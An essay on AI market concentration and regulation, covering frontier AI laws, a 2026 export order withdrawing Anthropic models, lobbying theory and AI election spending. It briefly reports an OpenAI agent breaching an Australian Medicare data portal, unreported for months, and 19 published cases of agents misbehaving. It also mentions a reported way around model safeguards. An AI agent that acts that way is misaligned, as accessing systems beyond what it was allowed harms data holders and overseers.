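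Suppose five companies each control a different layer of the AI supply chain, and each has an independent 30 percent chance of objecting to a dangerous plan. The chance that at least one objects is 83 percent. If all five merge, there is still no race, but only one company can object, so the chance falls to 30 percent. Some writers on AI safety therefore prefer mergers between rivals to mergers across layers. Competition authorities usually take the opposite view, because mergers between rivals are more likely to raise prices.

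The argument holds only if suppliers are willing to object. A chipmaker earns more when its customers train larger models, so it may not want to slow them down. Companies in different layers of the industry may not be independent either. Google and Amazon, for example, own stakes in Anthropic.

Unlike the imaginary industry, the real one has several rivals at the frontier and is increasingly integrated across layers. Developers could therefore race each other without independent companies in other layers to check them. For example, if a law required cloud providers to report large training runs, Google would have to report its own.

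### Who the new laws cover

Recent laws on frontier AI apply their strictest rules to a few large developers. *New York RAISE Act* (2026), from the trade publication The Paypers, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describe the newest American laws.

| Law | Threshold for the main duties | Selected duties | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | Test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents | August 2025 |
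| California SB 53 | Revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a safety framework and report incidents within 15 days | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developer with revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developer | Pay for an independent audit every year from 2028 | January 2027 |

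None of these laws lists the companies it covers. The five frontier developers in Epoch AI's estimates all belong to businesses with revenue far above $500 million, so Belfield's range of five to ten companies is probably about right for the state laws. The European law probably covers more companies, since its compute threshold is lower and it has no minimum revenue.

An Nvidia H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If H100s achieve 40 percent of that in practice, 100,000 of them would take 29 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. In 2024, according to Sastry and colleagues, no publicly known model had exceeded that total. By the end of 2025, Anthropic was using enough compute to exceed it in under three days.

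Compute is also an imperfect guide to what a model can do. Belfield puts GPT-4 at 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the European threshold. DeepSeek's V3 is a better model than GPT-4, but its training run cost just over $5 million. At $2 an hour for each chip, that pays for about 2.5 million chip-hours, or roughly 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the threshold would cover GPT-4 but not V3. The European Commission can add individual models that fall below the threshold, but it has to identify them first.

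LawAI, a research organisation, recommends using compute thresholds as a first filter, complemented by tests of each model's capabilities. Revenue thresholds miss capable developers that earn little. If cheap imitation spreads, laws that use these thresholds will still cover the largest companies but a smaller share of the models that could cause harm.

### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models

In early June 2026, Trump signed an executive order asking for a voluntary system in which developers would give the government access to new models before release. De Mooy (2026) writes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that a group led by the National Security Agency was to design the system and that access could last up to 30 days. The order explicitly did not authorise compulsory licensing.

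On 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign person could use its Fable 5 or Mythos 5 models, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no quick way to block only foreigners, so it disabled both models for everyone. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites public reports that an American company had warned officials about a way around the safeguards that gave users access to the models' full ability to find and exploit software flaws.

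The legal basis was new. Mayer Brown, a law firm, notes that the department published three opinions between 2009 and 2014 in which it treated remote use of cloud software as something other than an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

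The department partly relaxed the order on 26 June, letting selected partners use Mythos 5 again. Bove (2026) reports that Anthropic restored worldwide access to Fable after the department relaxed the order further on 30 June. By then, OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners at the government's request, and had told officials who they were. It waited until July for approval to release the model widely. According to the risk-analysis company RANE (2026), OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

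These events are strong evidence that a government can act quickly against a few large developers. They also show that this speed depends on who runs the model. Anthropic could comply on the same day because Fable and Mythos ran on computers it controlled. If it had published their weights, a letter to Anthropic would not have removed the copies other people had downloaded.

### What governments did not know

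The evidence about what governments know is less encouraging. Even in June, officials seem to have acted on a company's warning rather than on their own staff's findings. A few months later, Australia learned of a serious incident that had gone unreported for a long time.

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks with little supervision) breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), from the magazine Information Age, reports that nobody told the government until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Having only a few developers to oversee was little help to Australian officials while they didn't know about the breach.

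The breach was one of many such incidents. Fortune reported in October that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. Reporting deadlines such as New York's 72-hour limit could shorten delays like Australia's, but only for incidents that meet the legal definition. The reports would go to New York, so Australia would need its own law or an agreement to share them.

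Concentration helps a government that already suspects a problem, because an agency can question much of the frontier AI industry with a few subpoenas. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, asked both companies for records on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. The FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said it had sent similar demands to people at other AI companies.

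The agency also needed no new law, because it used its existing power to investigate unfair or deceptive business practices. But subpoenas are a poor substitute for testing before release, because the agency investigated after incidents had occurred, and a company can describe its safeguards honestly and still build a dangerous model.

### Dependence on the developers

Regulators depend on developers for expertise as well as information. Sastry and colleagues note that many AI professors have moved to industry, where they can get far more compute, and worry that fewer independent researchers will be left to check companies' claims. Heim and colleagues disclose that several of the 19 people who wrote the original research worked at OpenAI, and they tell readers that suspicion is healthy. Employees of a leading developer therefore helped make the case for monitoring such developers, though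 this doesn't make the argument wrong.

Governments can reduce this dependence by employing their own specialists, as the AI safety institutes in Britain and elsewhere do. Having only a few developers makes this cheaper, since one team can cover all of them. It may also make it harder for the specialists to stay independent, because nearly everyone with experience in frontier AI will have worked for one of the companies under review or may hope to work for one later.

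Governments also use the models they oversee. Some of the first organisations to regain Mythos 5 run and defend American critical infrastructure. The decision to restore their access early suggests that officials thought they needed the model despite the danger that had led to the order. If public services depend heavily on one developer, a government's threat to shut down its models becomes less believable.

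A second supplier can give the government more leverage over an AI developer. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes a dispute between the government and Anthropic over a contract for classified systems. OpenAI signed a contract a day after the government acted against Anthropic. If Anthropic had been the only supplier, the Defense Department would have had to accept its terms or do without. So one developer may be harder to control than three, even if a few are easier to control than hundreds.

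Concentration also makes any single failure more serious. Vipra and Korinek note that an error in a widely used model can spread to every product that depends on it, and that a developer can cut off thousands of businesses by withdrawing access. Suppose ten models each serve a tenth of a country's hospitals, and each model has a 1 percent chance of failing in a given year. The expected share of hospitals affected is 1 percent, the same as if one such model served them all. But if that one model fails, every hospital is affected at once, and none can take patients from the others.

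A regulator could examine that one model ten times as thoroughly. If this reduced the chance of failure to 0.2 percent, the hospitals might be better off despite the risk of a national breakdown. The quality of oversight therefore matters more in a concentrated market.

### Open-weight models

The pre-release system covers only closed models, though the administration has told companies that it might add open-weight models, according to *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026). *Scoop* (Axios, 2026) reported in August that the system applied to models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks, but did not clearly define "state-of-the-art". The administration had not published the system by October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

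Open-weight models have recently been about four months behind the best closed ones. If a government restricts a closed model because it can help people break into computer networks, anyone may be able to download a model with similar abilities only about four months later. The average lag may not apply to every dangerous skill. Four months is useful time to repair software, but restrictions on a few closed developers would mostly delay wider access to a capability rather than prevent it.

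The developers of open-weight models still need chips, so compute monitoring could identify some of them before they release a model. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work if governments apply them at the right points in the supply chain. Once a model is released, the American government may have fewer options. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, writes that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left it a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

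Many of the leading developers are Chinese. A lobbyist told Axios (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026) that voluntary cooperation was never going to suit models such as Qwen. Belfield proposes keeping chips from developers who won't accept oversight, but acknowledges that this would be much less persuasive if better algorithms let developers manage with less compute. DeepSeek's V3 is an early example of that problem.

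### Abuse by government

A government that can easily regulate a few developers can also easily pressure them. This could lead to what Yakovlev called business capture, in which officials gain control over companies. Heim and colleagues warn that central control over compute could give officials more opportunities to engage in corruption and increase their own power, and give companies more reason to seek influence.

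The June order shows how few people such a decision can involve. A senior Commerce Department official told Congress that no other agency had reviewed the order and that no such review was necessary (S&P Global, 2026). The government hadn't published the order either, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, also on Just Security, describes an administration that prefers to govern through broad executive discretion, bypassing ordinary rulemaking.

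The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that often criticises Trump, warns that a president could, for example, secretly give one political party early access to a new model before an election, or delay one company's release while approving a release from a competitor in which his family had invested. It doesn't allege that either has happened, and it accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But the administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over a separate attempt to label the company a supply-chain risk, so outsiders had reason to wonder about the administration's motives.

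A hostile government could also misuse its power over an industry with many developers, but doing so quietly would be harder. It would probably need a general rule to restrict 500 developers, and companies could read that rule and challenge it in court. A letter was enough to restrict one developer, and OpenAI's decision two weeks later suggests that a request may be enough once other companies have seen what happened to the first.

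## Do concentrated industries have more influence over government?

Companies tend to lobby more after they merge. After mergers among American car dealers, legislatures passed more of the bills that dealers supported. Concentration helps an industry mainly by making its members more willing to pay for lobbying that benefits them all. But thousands of small businesses can also be influential if they organise well, and large companies often want opposite things from government.

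### Theories of influence

Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why a few large firms will pay for lobbying, while thousands of small ones will each leave it to the others because a favourable law also helps companies that did nothing to get it. Consumers usually have even less reason to lobby. If a rule transfers $1 billion from 100 million households to one industry, each household loses $10, which is too little to justify even learning about the rule.

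George Stigler applied similar reasoning to regulators in 1971. He argued that industries usually seek regulation for their own benefit, whereas many economists had assumed that governments regulate to protect the public. A government can give an industry subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products and enforce minimum prices. *State Capture in Transition*, by Hellman and Kaufmann, quotes Stigler's view that the industry gains less from such favours than the rest of the community loses. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) applies both theories to new technology and expects companies such as Google to shape the rules meant to constrain them.

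Sam Peltzman replied in 1976 that politicians also need consumers' votes, so they choose a price somewhere between the competitive level and the monopoly level. Suppose those prices are $10 and $20, and politicians choose $15. Farmers who would otherwise compete the price down to $10 gain $5 a unit from regulation, while an electricity monopoly that would otherwise charge $20 loses $5. A highly concentrated industry may therefore have the most to lose from regulation, even if it is good at lobbying.

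In 1983 Gary Becker described politics as a contest between pressure groups, in which a group's success depends on how well organised its opponents are. He also expected wasteful policies to meet more resistance. If a tariff gives steelmakers $1 billion, carmakers will fight it harder when it costs them $2 billion than when it costs them $1.1 billion. About half of manufacturing output goes to other industries, so such conflicts are common. *Lobbying Competition Over Trade Policy* tested a model of these conflicts with data from more than 40 countries and found that tariffs fitted the model's predictions.

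Luigi Zingales, in *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm* (2017), described how money and political power can reinforce each other. A company can use its profits to gain political influence, then use that influence to keep out competitors and protect its profits. If this is right, concentration is partly a result of political influence as well as a cause of it, and a company could stay dominant long after it loses the product advantage that made it successful.

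### A simple model of lobbying

Olson's argument is easier to assess with numbers. Suppose a rule is worth $1 billion to an industry, and total lobbying of L million dollars succeeds with probability L/(L + 10). The firms are equal in size, and each pays for its own lobbying and receives a share s of the gain. A firm keeps spending until another dollar of lobbying adds only a dollar to its own expected gain, which happens when

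1,000s × 10/(L + 10)² = 1, so L = √(10,000s) − 10.

If the formula gives zero or less, nobody lobbies.

| Number of equal firms | Each firm's share of the gain (%) | Total lobbying ($ millions) | Chance of success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| 2 | 50 | 61 | 86 |
| 5 | 20 | 35 | 78 |
| 10 | 10 | 22 | 68 |
| 100 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the model, most of the increase in influence comes well before the industry is down to one firm. Going from a hundred firms to ten raises the chance of success from zero to 68 percent, while going from five to one adds only 12 percentage points. If the model is roughly right, splitting five large companies into ten would do little to weaken their lobbying.

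The result depends heavily on the assumption that firms can't agree to share the cost, which they try to do through trade associations. If ten firms could sign a binding agreement, they would together spend $90 million, the same as a single firm, and be about $148 million better off in total.

The result also depends on the assumption that firms are equal in size. Suppose one firm has 40 percent of the market, sixty others have 1 percent each, and they share the gain in the same proportions. The large firm spends $53 million and the others spend nothing. The chance of success is 84 percent, higher than with five equal firms, although the Herfindahl-Hirschman index is lower (1,660 compared with 2,000). The size of the largest firm may therefore predict an industry's lobbying better than the index does.

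The model also assumes that the rule is worth $1 billion however many firms there are. But competing firms pass some of the benefit on to customers, as Cowgill, Prat and Valletti (2024) point out in *Political Power and Market Power*. In their standard model of competition, a rule worth $1 billion to a monopolist is worth about $890 million to two firms combined. Extending the same calculation to ten firms gives a combined value of about $330 million. At that value, they would spend only $8 million on lobbying and succeed 45 percent of the time. Merging would therefore give these firms a reason to lobby more even if they already shared the cost perfectly.

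Finally, the model leaves out lobbying against the rule. If opponents spend $90 million, the chance of success becomes L/(L + 100). A single firm then increases its spending to $216 million and still succeeds 68 percent of the time, while ten firms stop lobbying. Organised opposition can thus make concentration more important, because it can deter a fragmented industry but not a single firm.

### What happens after mergers

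Comparing companies that merge with companies that don't is a poor test of these theories, because merging companies tend to be larger and large companies lobby more anyway. In Cowgill and colleagues' data on listed American companies from 1999 to 2017, those that merged with another listed company spent an average of $334,000 on federal lobbying every six months, while the others spent $21,000. But the merging companies also had more than eight times as much revenue.

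Cowgill and colleagues followed the same companies over time. They added together the lobbying spending of companies that would later merge, so that combining two budgets wouldn't count as an increase. After allowing for revenue and industry trends, they found that the average merger was followed by about $70,000 more lobbying spending every six months.

They also used the fact that mergers come in waves. A company that earned most of its revenue in industries where many others were merging was more likely to merge itself, whatever its own political plans. This method gave larger estimates, of $140,000 to $180,000. Together, the two methods imply that merging companies increased their lobbying by roughly 15 to 35 percent.

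The details fit the theory fairly well. The increase was larger when the companies were big and when they came from the same industry, since those mergers reduce competition more. Trade associations also spent more after mergers among companies in their industry. Cowgill and colleagues found little sign that companies had increased their lobbying beforehand to get the merger approved. Executives also did not spend more time discussing political risks with investors afterwards, as they might have if the merger had attracted hostile attention.

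The estimates from merger waves would still be misleading if the cause of a wave also gave companies more to lobby about, as a change in regulation could. The simpler before-and-after result held up when Cowgill and colleagues controlled for everything that affected a whole industry in the same six months. That check doesn't rule out events particular to one company, such as the arrival of a chief executive who favors both acquisitions and political activity.

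### The car dealers

Moshary and Slattery (2024) provide stronger causal evidence in *Consolidation and Political Influence in the Auto Retail Industry*. They studied 28 large acquisitions by car-dealer groups in 27 American states. Afterwards, the industry's spending on lobbying state governments rose by 55 to 70 percent, or $135,000 to $175,000 a year in the average state.

A boom in car sales might have caused both the acquisitions and the lobbying, so Moshary and Slattery compared acquisitions in the interior of a state with acquisitions near its borders. A dealer near a border gains less from influencing its own state's laws. If the state cuts its sales tax, for example, customers from the neighbouring state still pay their own state's rate. Acquisitions near borders should therefore do less to encourage lobbying, even if they are just as good for business. Lobbying rose 86 percent in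 states where few car markets crossed a border and didn't change in the others.

Much as Olson would have expected, independent dealers and regional associations became less likely to lobby for themselves after acquisitions that increased lobbying by the state's main dealer association. The industry's total lobbying still rose.

Moshary and Slattery could also check whether the lobbying worked, because six of the states require lobbyists to report which bills they support. Bills that dealers supported were 7.2 percentage points more likely to become law after an acquisition, from a starting rate of 43 percent.

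The industry remained extremely fragmented. On average, the concentration index for a state's dealerships rose from 66 to 80, far below the 1,800 that marks a highly concentrated market. The typical buyer acquired seven or eight dealerships in a state with hundreds, so an increase of more than 50% in the whole industry's lobbying is surprisingly large. The estimate is based on only 28 acquisitions, so its direction is more trustworthy than its size. But if the result is even roughly right, competition authorities that look only at concentrated markets could miss most of the political effects of mergers.

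### Separate lobbying and joint lobbying

Concentration also affects how companies lobby. *Competition and Political Organization* (Bombardini and Trebbi, 2011) examined lobbying on trade policy by American industries between 1999 and 2001. Companies in concentrated industries did more of the lobbying themselves, while those in competitive industries relied more on trade associations. The share of an industry's lobbying that companies did themselves was also about 4 to 6 percentage points higher when customers found their products hard to replace.

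A simple reading of Olson would predict that competitive industries find it hardest to cooperate. Bombardini and Trebbi explain the opposite pattern by what companies can gain from lobbying alone. If a maker of ordinary steel bars wins a tariff on its own type of bar and raises its price, customers switch to another domestic producer, so it wants a tariff that covers the whole industry. A company with a distinctive product can profit from a tariff that protects only that product.

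In an earlier version of the research, Bombardini and Trebbi found that industries that lobbied mainly through associions received more trade protection than industries whose companies lobbied separately. This is a correlation, and the industries may have differed in other ways, but it does not fit well with the view that the most concentrated industries get the most from government.

Lobbying can also make companies larger. *The Effects of Firms' Lobbying on Resource Misallocation* (Huneeus and Kim, 2018) estimates that a 10 percent increase in a company's lobbying raises its revenue by 3 percent. The estimate relies on changes in congressional committees, which can make a local politician more valuable to companies with headquarters nearby. It assumes that a committee seat affects those companies' revenue only through their lobbying. If politicians also help local employers without being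 asked, the estimate is too high. But if it is even partly right, some companies are large because they lobby, and simply comparing the lobbying of large and small companies would exaggerate how much size increases lobbying.

### State capture after communism

Research on state capture covers a more extreme kind of influence, in which companies pay officials to change the law. Hellman and colleagues used a 1999 survey of nearly 4,000 firms in 22 former communist countries. Managers were asked whether private payments to parliament, government, the courts, the central bank or political parties had affected their business, and whether they made such payments themselves.

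Firms with above-average market shares often had no need to pay bribes. Many were large, state-owned companies from the communist period that could influence laws through their existing ties to officials. The firms that paid were more often new private businesses with insecure property rights and powerful competitors. Hellman and colleagues interpret the bribes as a way for newcomers to buy protection that established firms already had. Looking only for bribery would therefore have missed much of the dominant firms' influence.

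Hellman and Kaufmann report that in countries where these payments were common, the firms that made them grew more than twice as fast as other firms. Where payments were rare, they brought few advantages. Firms as a whole grew about ten percentage points less over three years in the high-capture countries. Those countries also had weaker courts and less complete economic reforms, so capture may not have caused the whole difference.

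*Laws for Sale* avoided some of these problems by comparing regions within Russia between 1992 and 2000. It measured capture by counting the advantages that regional laws gave particular firms. Politically powerful firms did better and firms without connections did worse, but the paper found no evidence of an effect on overall growth. Capture slowed the growth of small businesses and reduced the state's ability to collect tax. Firms that gain influence over a government may therefore weaken both its willingness and its ability to tax.

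Political conditions seem to matter at least as much as market structure. Hellman and colleagues estimate that moving from partial to fuller civil liberties could reduce capture by 15 to 30 percentage points. The survey did not compare concentrated industries with competitive ones, so it is better evidence that powerful firms can distort the law than that concentration makes them do it.

### When small businesses win

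Industries can have influence without being concentrated, and farming is the usual example. It consists largely of separate family businesses, yet the United States, the European Union and Japan have subsidised it for generations. Olson's explanation was that farm organisations sold their members insurance and other services that non-members couldn't get as cheaply, then used the membership to support lobbying.

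Car dealers have had similar success in lobbying. The United States has almost 17,000 franchised dealerships, and their state associations lobby nearly every year. ICLE, a free-market research group, reports that all 50 states have laws protecting dealers and that many forbid manufacturers to sell cars directly to customers. The dealers' opponents include some of the world's largest manufacturers, but these have factories in relatively few states, while nearly every legislator represents some dealers and their employees.

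In 2009, General Motors and Chrysler planned to stop supplying more than 2,000 dealerships. *Political Power in the Auto Industry* (Buchanan, 2009) describes how the House of Representatives passed a measure that would let those dealers appeal through arbitration. Both manufacturers had just needed a government rescue, which probably weakened their influence, but the vote is still hard to explain if influence depends mainly on size.

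Greater competition can also increase lobbying. *Lobbying Behind the Frontier*, by Bombardini, Cutinelli Rendina and Trebbi, found that American companies lobbied more when Chinese imports increased, and that companies with less advanced technology did most of the additional lobbying. A company that is falling behind may find it cheaper to lobby for protection than to improve its technology.

### When large companies disagree

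Companies in the same industry often want different rules, although the lobbying model assumes they all want the same one. Exporters usually want freer trade, while companies that sell only at home may want protection from imports. Kim's *Political Cleavages within Industry* found that much of the variation in American tariffs is between similar products in the same industry, which suggests that individual companies win tariff terms for their own products.

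A market leader might want an expensive licensing rule that its main rival opposes. If each spends $20 million, the industry spends $40 million on lobbying and may get nothing. If they merge, they can spend $5 million and face no opponent. Cowgill and colleagues acknowledge that such a merger would reduce lobbying. But the industry's influence would have grown, so a fall in lobbying does not necessarily benefit the public.

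Very large companies also make attractive political targets. American administrations of both parties sued Google for monopolisation, in 2020 and 2023, even though it could afford as much lobbying as almost anyone. This is consistent with Peltzman's view that politicians can win votes by opposing an industry. The evidence from investor calls suggests that ordinary mergers don't provoke this reaction, but few of those mergers created a company that most voters would recognise.

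### Tullock's puzzle

The economist Gordon Tullock noticed that companies spend very little on politics compared with what governments can give them. Bombardini and Trebbi put federal lobbying in 2006 at $2.59 billion, about 0.1 percent of what the American government spent that year. Among the companies that Cowgill and colleagues studied, 84 percent never lobbied the federal government, and half of those that did spent no more than about $56,000 a year.

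The estimate by Huneeus and Kim makes this harder to understand. A company with $1 billion in revenue and a $1 million lobbying budget could apparently gain $30 million in revenue by spending another $100,000 on lobbying. Even at a 10 percent profit margin, the added revenue would yield $3 million in profit. If such opportunities were common, companies would presumably have taken them already.

Free riding is one explanation. In the model above, ten firms stop lobbying when another dollar would still bring the industry $10, because the firm that spends it receives only $1. Moshary and Slattery estimate returns on a similar scale, with the average acquisition gaining dealers about $2.8 million in the following year, many times the cost of the extra lobbying. Their estimate assumes that dealers choose the most profitable amount of lobbying, so it can't prove that they do.

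Lobbying may also be less effective than it looks. Moshary and Slattery cite Karam Kang's research on the energy industry, which found that lobbying had only a small effect on whether a policy became law. The return on lobbying was still about 130 percent because the policies were worth so much.

Much influence also never appears in lobbying reports, because politicians may protect a large employer or investor without being asked. Lobbying budgets are therefore a poor measure of a company's power when the government already depends on it, as may be the case with the largest AI firms.

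### How strong is the causal evidence?

There is good evidence that some mergers increase lobbying in the United States. The car-dealer study is the most convincing because lobbying rose only where the theory predicted it would. The national study covers many more industries, but it describes its results as "far from conclusive" and measures lobbying spending rather than its effect on policy. Evidence that mergers lead to more favourable laws comes mainly from car dealers in six states.

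Comparisons between industries provide weaker evidence that concentration increases influence. Cowgill and colleagues cite work by Nolan McCarty and Sepehr Shahshahani, who found no strong relationship between how concentrated an industry is and how concentrated its lobbying is. This doesn't contradict the merger studies, since industries differ in many ways that affect lobbying, but it suggests that concentration explains only a modest part of the differences in lobbying between industries.

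None of these studies shows what happens when an industry goes from five dominant companies to four, or from five to ten. The dealers were far more fragmented than AI developers or cloud providers, and in the model, further concentration matters less once each company has a large stake. An increase of $180,000 in lobbying every six months would be trivial for a hyperscaler. A hyperscaler's political influence probably depends more on how much the government needs its investment and expertise, which the merger studies did not measure.

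## Has the AI industry captured policy?

AI companies have helped weaken or delay several rules, most clearly in New York and the European Union. But many of them wanted a federal law to override state AI laws and haven't got one. Their biggest efforts to influence elections also failed. The evidence of capture is stronger for particular provisions than for AI policy as a whole, partly because the leading companies want different things.

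### Why capture is hard to prove

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) counts a policy as capture only if it harms the public interest and industry influence produced it, a test much like Carpenter and Moss's. A bad law that no company asked for is therefore not capture, and neither is a good law that companies lobbied for heavily.

The first part is the harder one to apply to AI. Experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues named 14 goals for AI regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, but no other goal came up in more than seven. Some of the goals, such as innovation and fairness, can conflict.

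People who share a goal may disagree about whether industry has captured policy because they disagree about the facts. Suppose a compulsory safety test costs developers and their customers $2 billion a year. One official believes it reduces the annual chance of a $1 trillion accident by 1 percentage point, which makes it worth $10 billion a year. Another believes the reduction is a tenth of that, which makes it worth $1 billion a year. If companies persuade the legislature to drop the test, the first official will see capture, while the second will see a sensible decision.

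### What the studies measured

Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts in January and February 2024 about the industry's influence on AI policy. Fifteen named agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems officials consider. Thirteen named advocacy, and ten named academic capture, in which companies steer the research that officials rely on. Most of the experts didn't think American AI policy was captured, but many worried about how much influence the industry had.

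Interviews can uncover dealings that leave no public record. However, the interviewer showed the experts a table of possible channels before asking which ones mattered, which may have prompted some of the answers. Only one of the experts worked in government at the time. The results are good evidence that people who follow AI policy consider agenda-setting widespread, but they can't show how often it changed a law.

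Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, worked from news reports instead. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture, ranging from lobbying and bribery to exaggerating what a technology can do, and found 249 instances in 100 articles. Of these articles, 89 contained at least one. That share can't be applied to AI policy as a whole, because 25 of the articles came from a collection the researchers had built up while discussing the subject. The other 75 were Reuters reports from around three international AI summits and the final negotiations over the EU AI Act. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the first group and 3 percent of the second, so the choice of articles greatly affected the results.

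The mechanisms were also hard to identify consistently. Two researchers read each article separately, then settled their differences by discussion. Before that discussion, they had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. Some of the mechanisms also would not meet Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture. For example, a developer that ignores copyright law counts as an instance, even if the law stays the same and the courts enforce it. Birhane and colleagues say they don't measure how much capture occurs. Their work is more useful as a catalogue of tactics and the arguments that accompany them. The most common argument, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 articles.

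*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tested a narrower idea called information capture, in which companies gain control over a decision by submitting large amounts of complex material. When an American agency proposes a rule or asks for advice, anyone can send it written comments. The researchers gathered 13,698 comments on 40 AI proposals and requests for information, discarded the short and duplicate ones, and used a language model to extract the sources cited in the remaining 2,664.

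Businesses cited less evidence than any other kind of organisation. In comments of equal length, universities, public bodies, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Just 38 commenters, ten of them businesses, made more than half of all self-citations. Tran and colleagues see little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through public comments alone.

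This is evidence against only one route to capture. A company that can meet officials in private has less need to cite sources in its comments, and earlier research by Susan Webb Yackee and others found that businesses had disproportionate influence on final rules. Trade associations, which often represent the same companies, cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses, so companies may leave that work to them. Many of the 40 proposals have not yet led to a regulation, so nobody can test whether the comments on them changed the final rule.

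### Lobbying

Washington lobbying firms received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. The figure leaves out companies' own lobbyists, so it misses much of what the largest companies spend. It also includes the full fee from any filing that mentions AI, even if most of the work concerned something else. The search terms used to find these filings included "big data" and "smart glasses".

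Some of this money came from the AI industry's opponents. The Recording Industry Association of America, which wants developers to respect its members' copyrights, paid outside lobbyists more than $1 million. Bloomberg Government compares that amount with what Nvidia paid. A society of composers and music publishers spent more on outside lobbyists than Anthropic did. Gary Becker would have expected such opposition to limit what AI companies can win.

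Companies must also disclose how much they spend on federal lobbying across all subjects. Meta spent $26.3 million in 2025, more than any other company in any industry, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026). Amazon spent $17.9 million and Alphabet $13.1 million. Tullock's puzzle applies here too, since Meta's lobbying spending was only about 0.2 percent of the federal income tax it avoided that year, by ITEP's count.

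The quarterly figures in the next table are in millions of dollars and come from Munis's *Big Tech is spending $226,000 a day on lobbying Congress* (2026) and Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Alphabet's last figure covers only Google.

| Company | First quarter of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 8.0 | 7.1 | 6.0 |
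| Alphabet | 3.7 | 4.1 | 3.6 |
| Anthropic | 0.4 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| OpenAI | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

Meta and Alphabet still spend the most on lobbying, but the growth comes from the frontier developers. In the third quarter of 2026, Meta's spending fell again, to $5.9 million (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, 61 percent more than a year earlier (POGO, *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, 2026).

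The number of lobbyists is also rising. Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI employed 307 in the first quarter of 2026 and 324 in the second, according to Issue One (2026), a political reform group. The second-quarter figure is about three lobbyists for every five members of Congress.

More lobbying doesn't always mean more influence, because companies also lobby when they are in trouble. Axios reports that Anthropic spent more on lobbying in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Yet in June the Commerce Department forced it to withdraw two models, and the company had to negotiate to bring them back.

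### The midterm elections

AI companies and their owners also spent heavily on the November 2026 congressional elections, mostly through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Campaign Legal Center calculates in *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) that industry donors had given more than $180 million to super PACs and to groups that don't name their donors. The super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate races, according to a tracker cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

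The money came from two opposing networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another of its largest donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million. The company gave millions more to a related non-profit on the condition that the money not be spent on elections.

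By late June 2026, groups that favoured more AI regulation had spent nearly $28 million on elections and groups that favoured less had spent $22 million, according to figures in Fortune. These figures don't support the view, common among critics, that AI money is a single force against regulation. The head of one AI safety group, for example, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

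The two networks spent $21.3 million of this on one candidate, Alex Bores, who had co-written New York's RAISE Act and was running in a Democratic congressional primary in New York City. Public First supported him and Leading the Future opposed him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

After that, the super PACs mostly avoided close contests. In late October, Sledge found that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The main exception was South Carolina, where committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham. She lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline."

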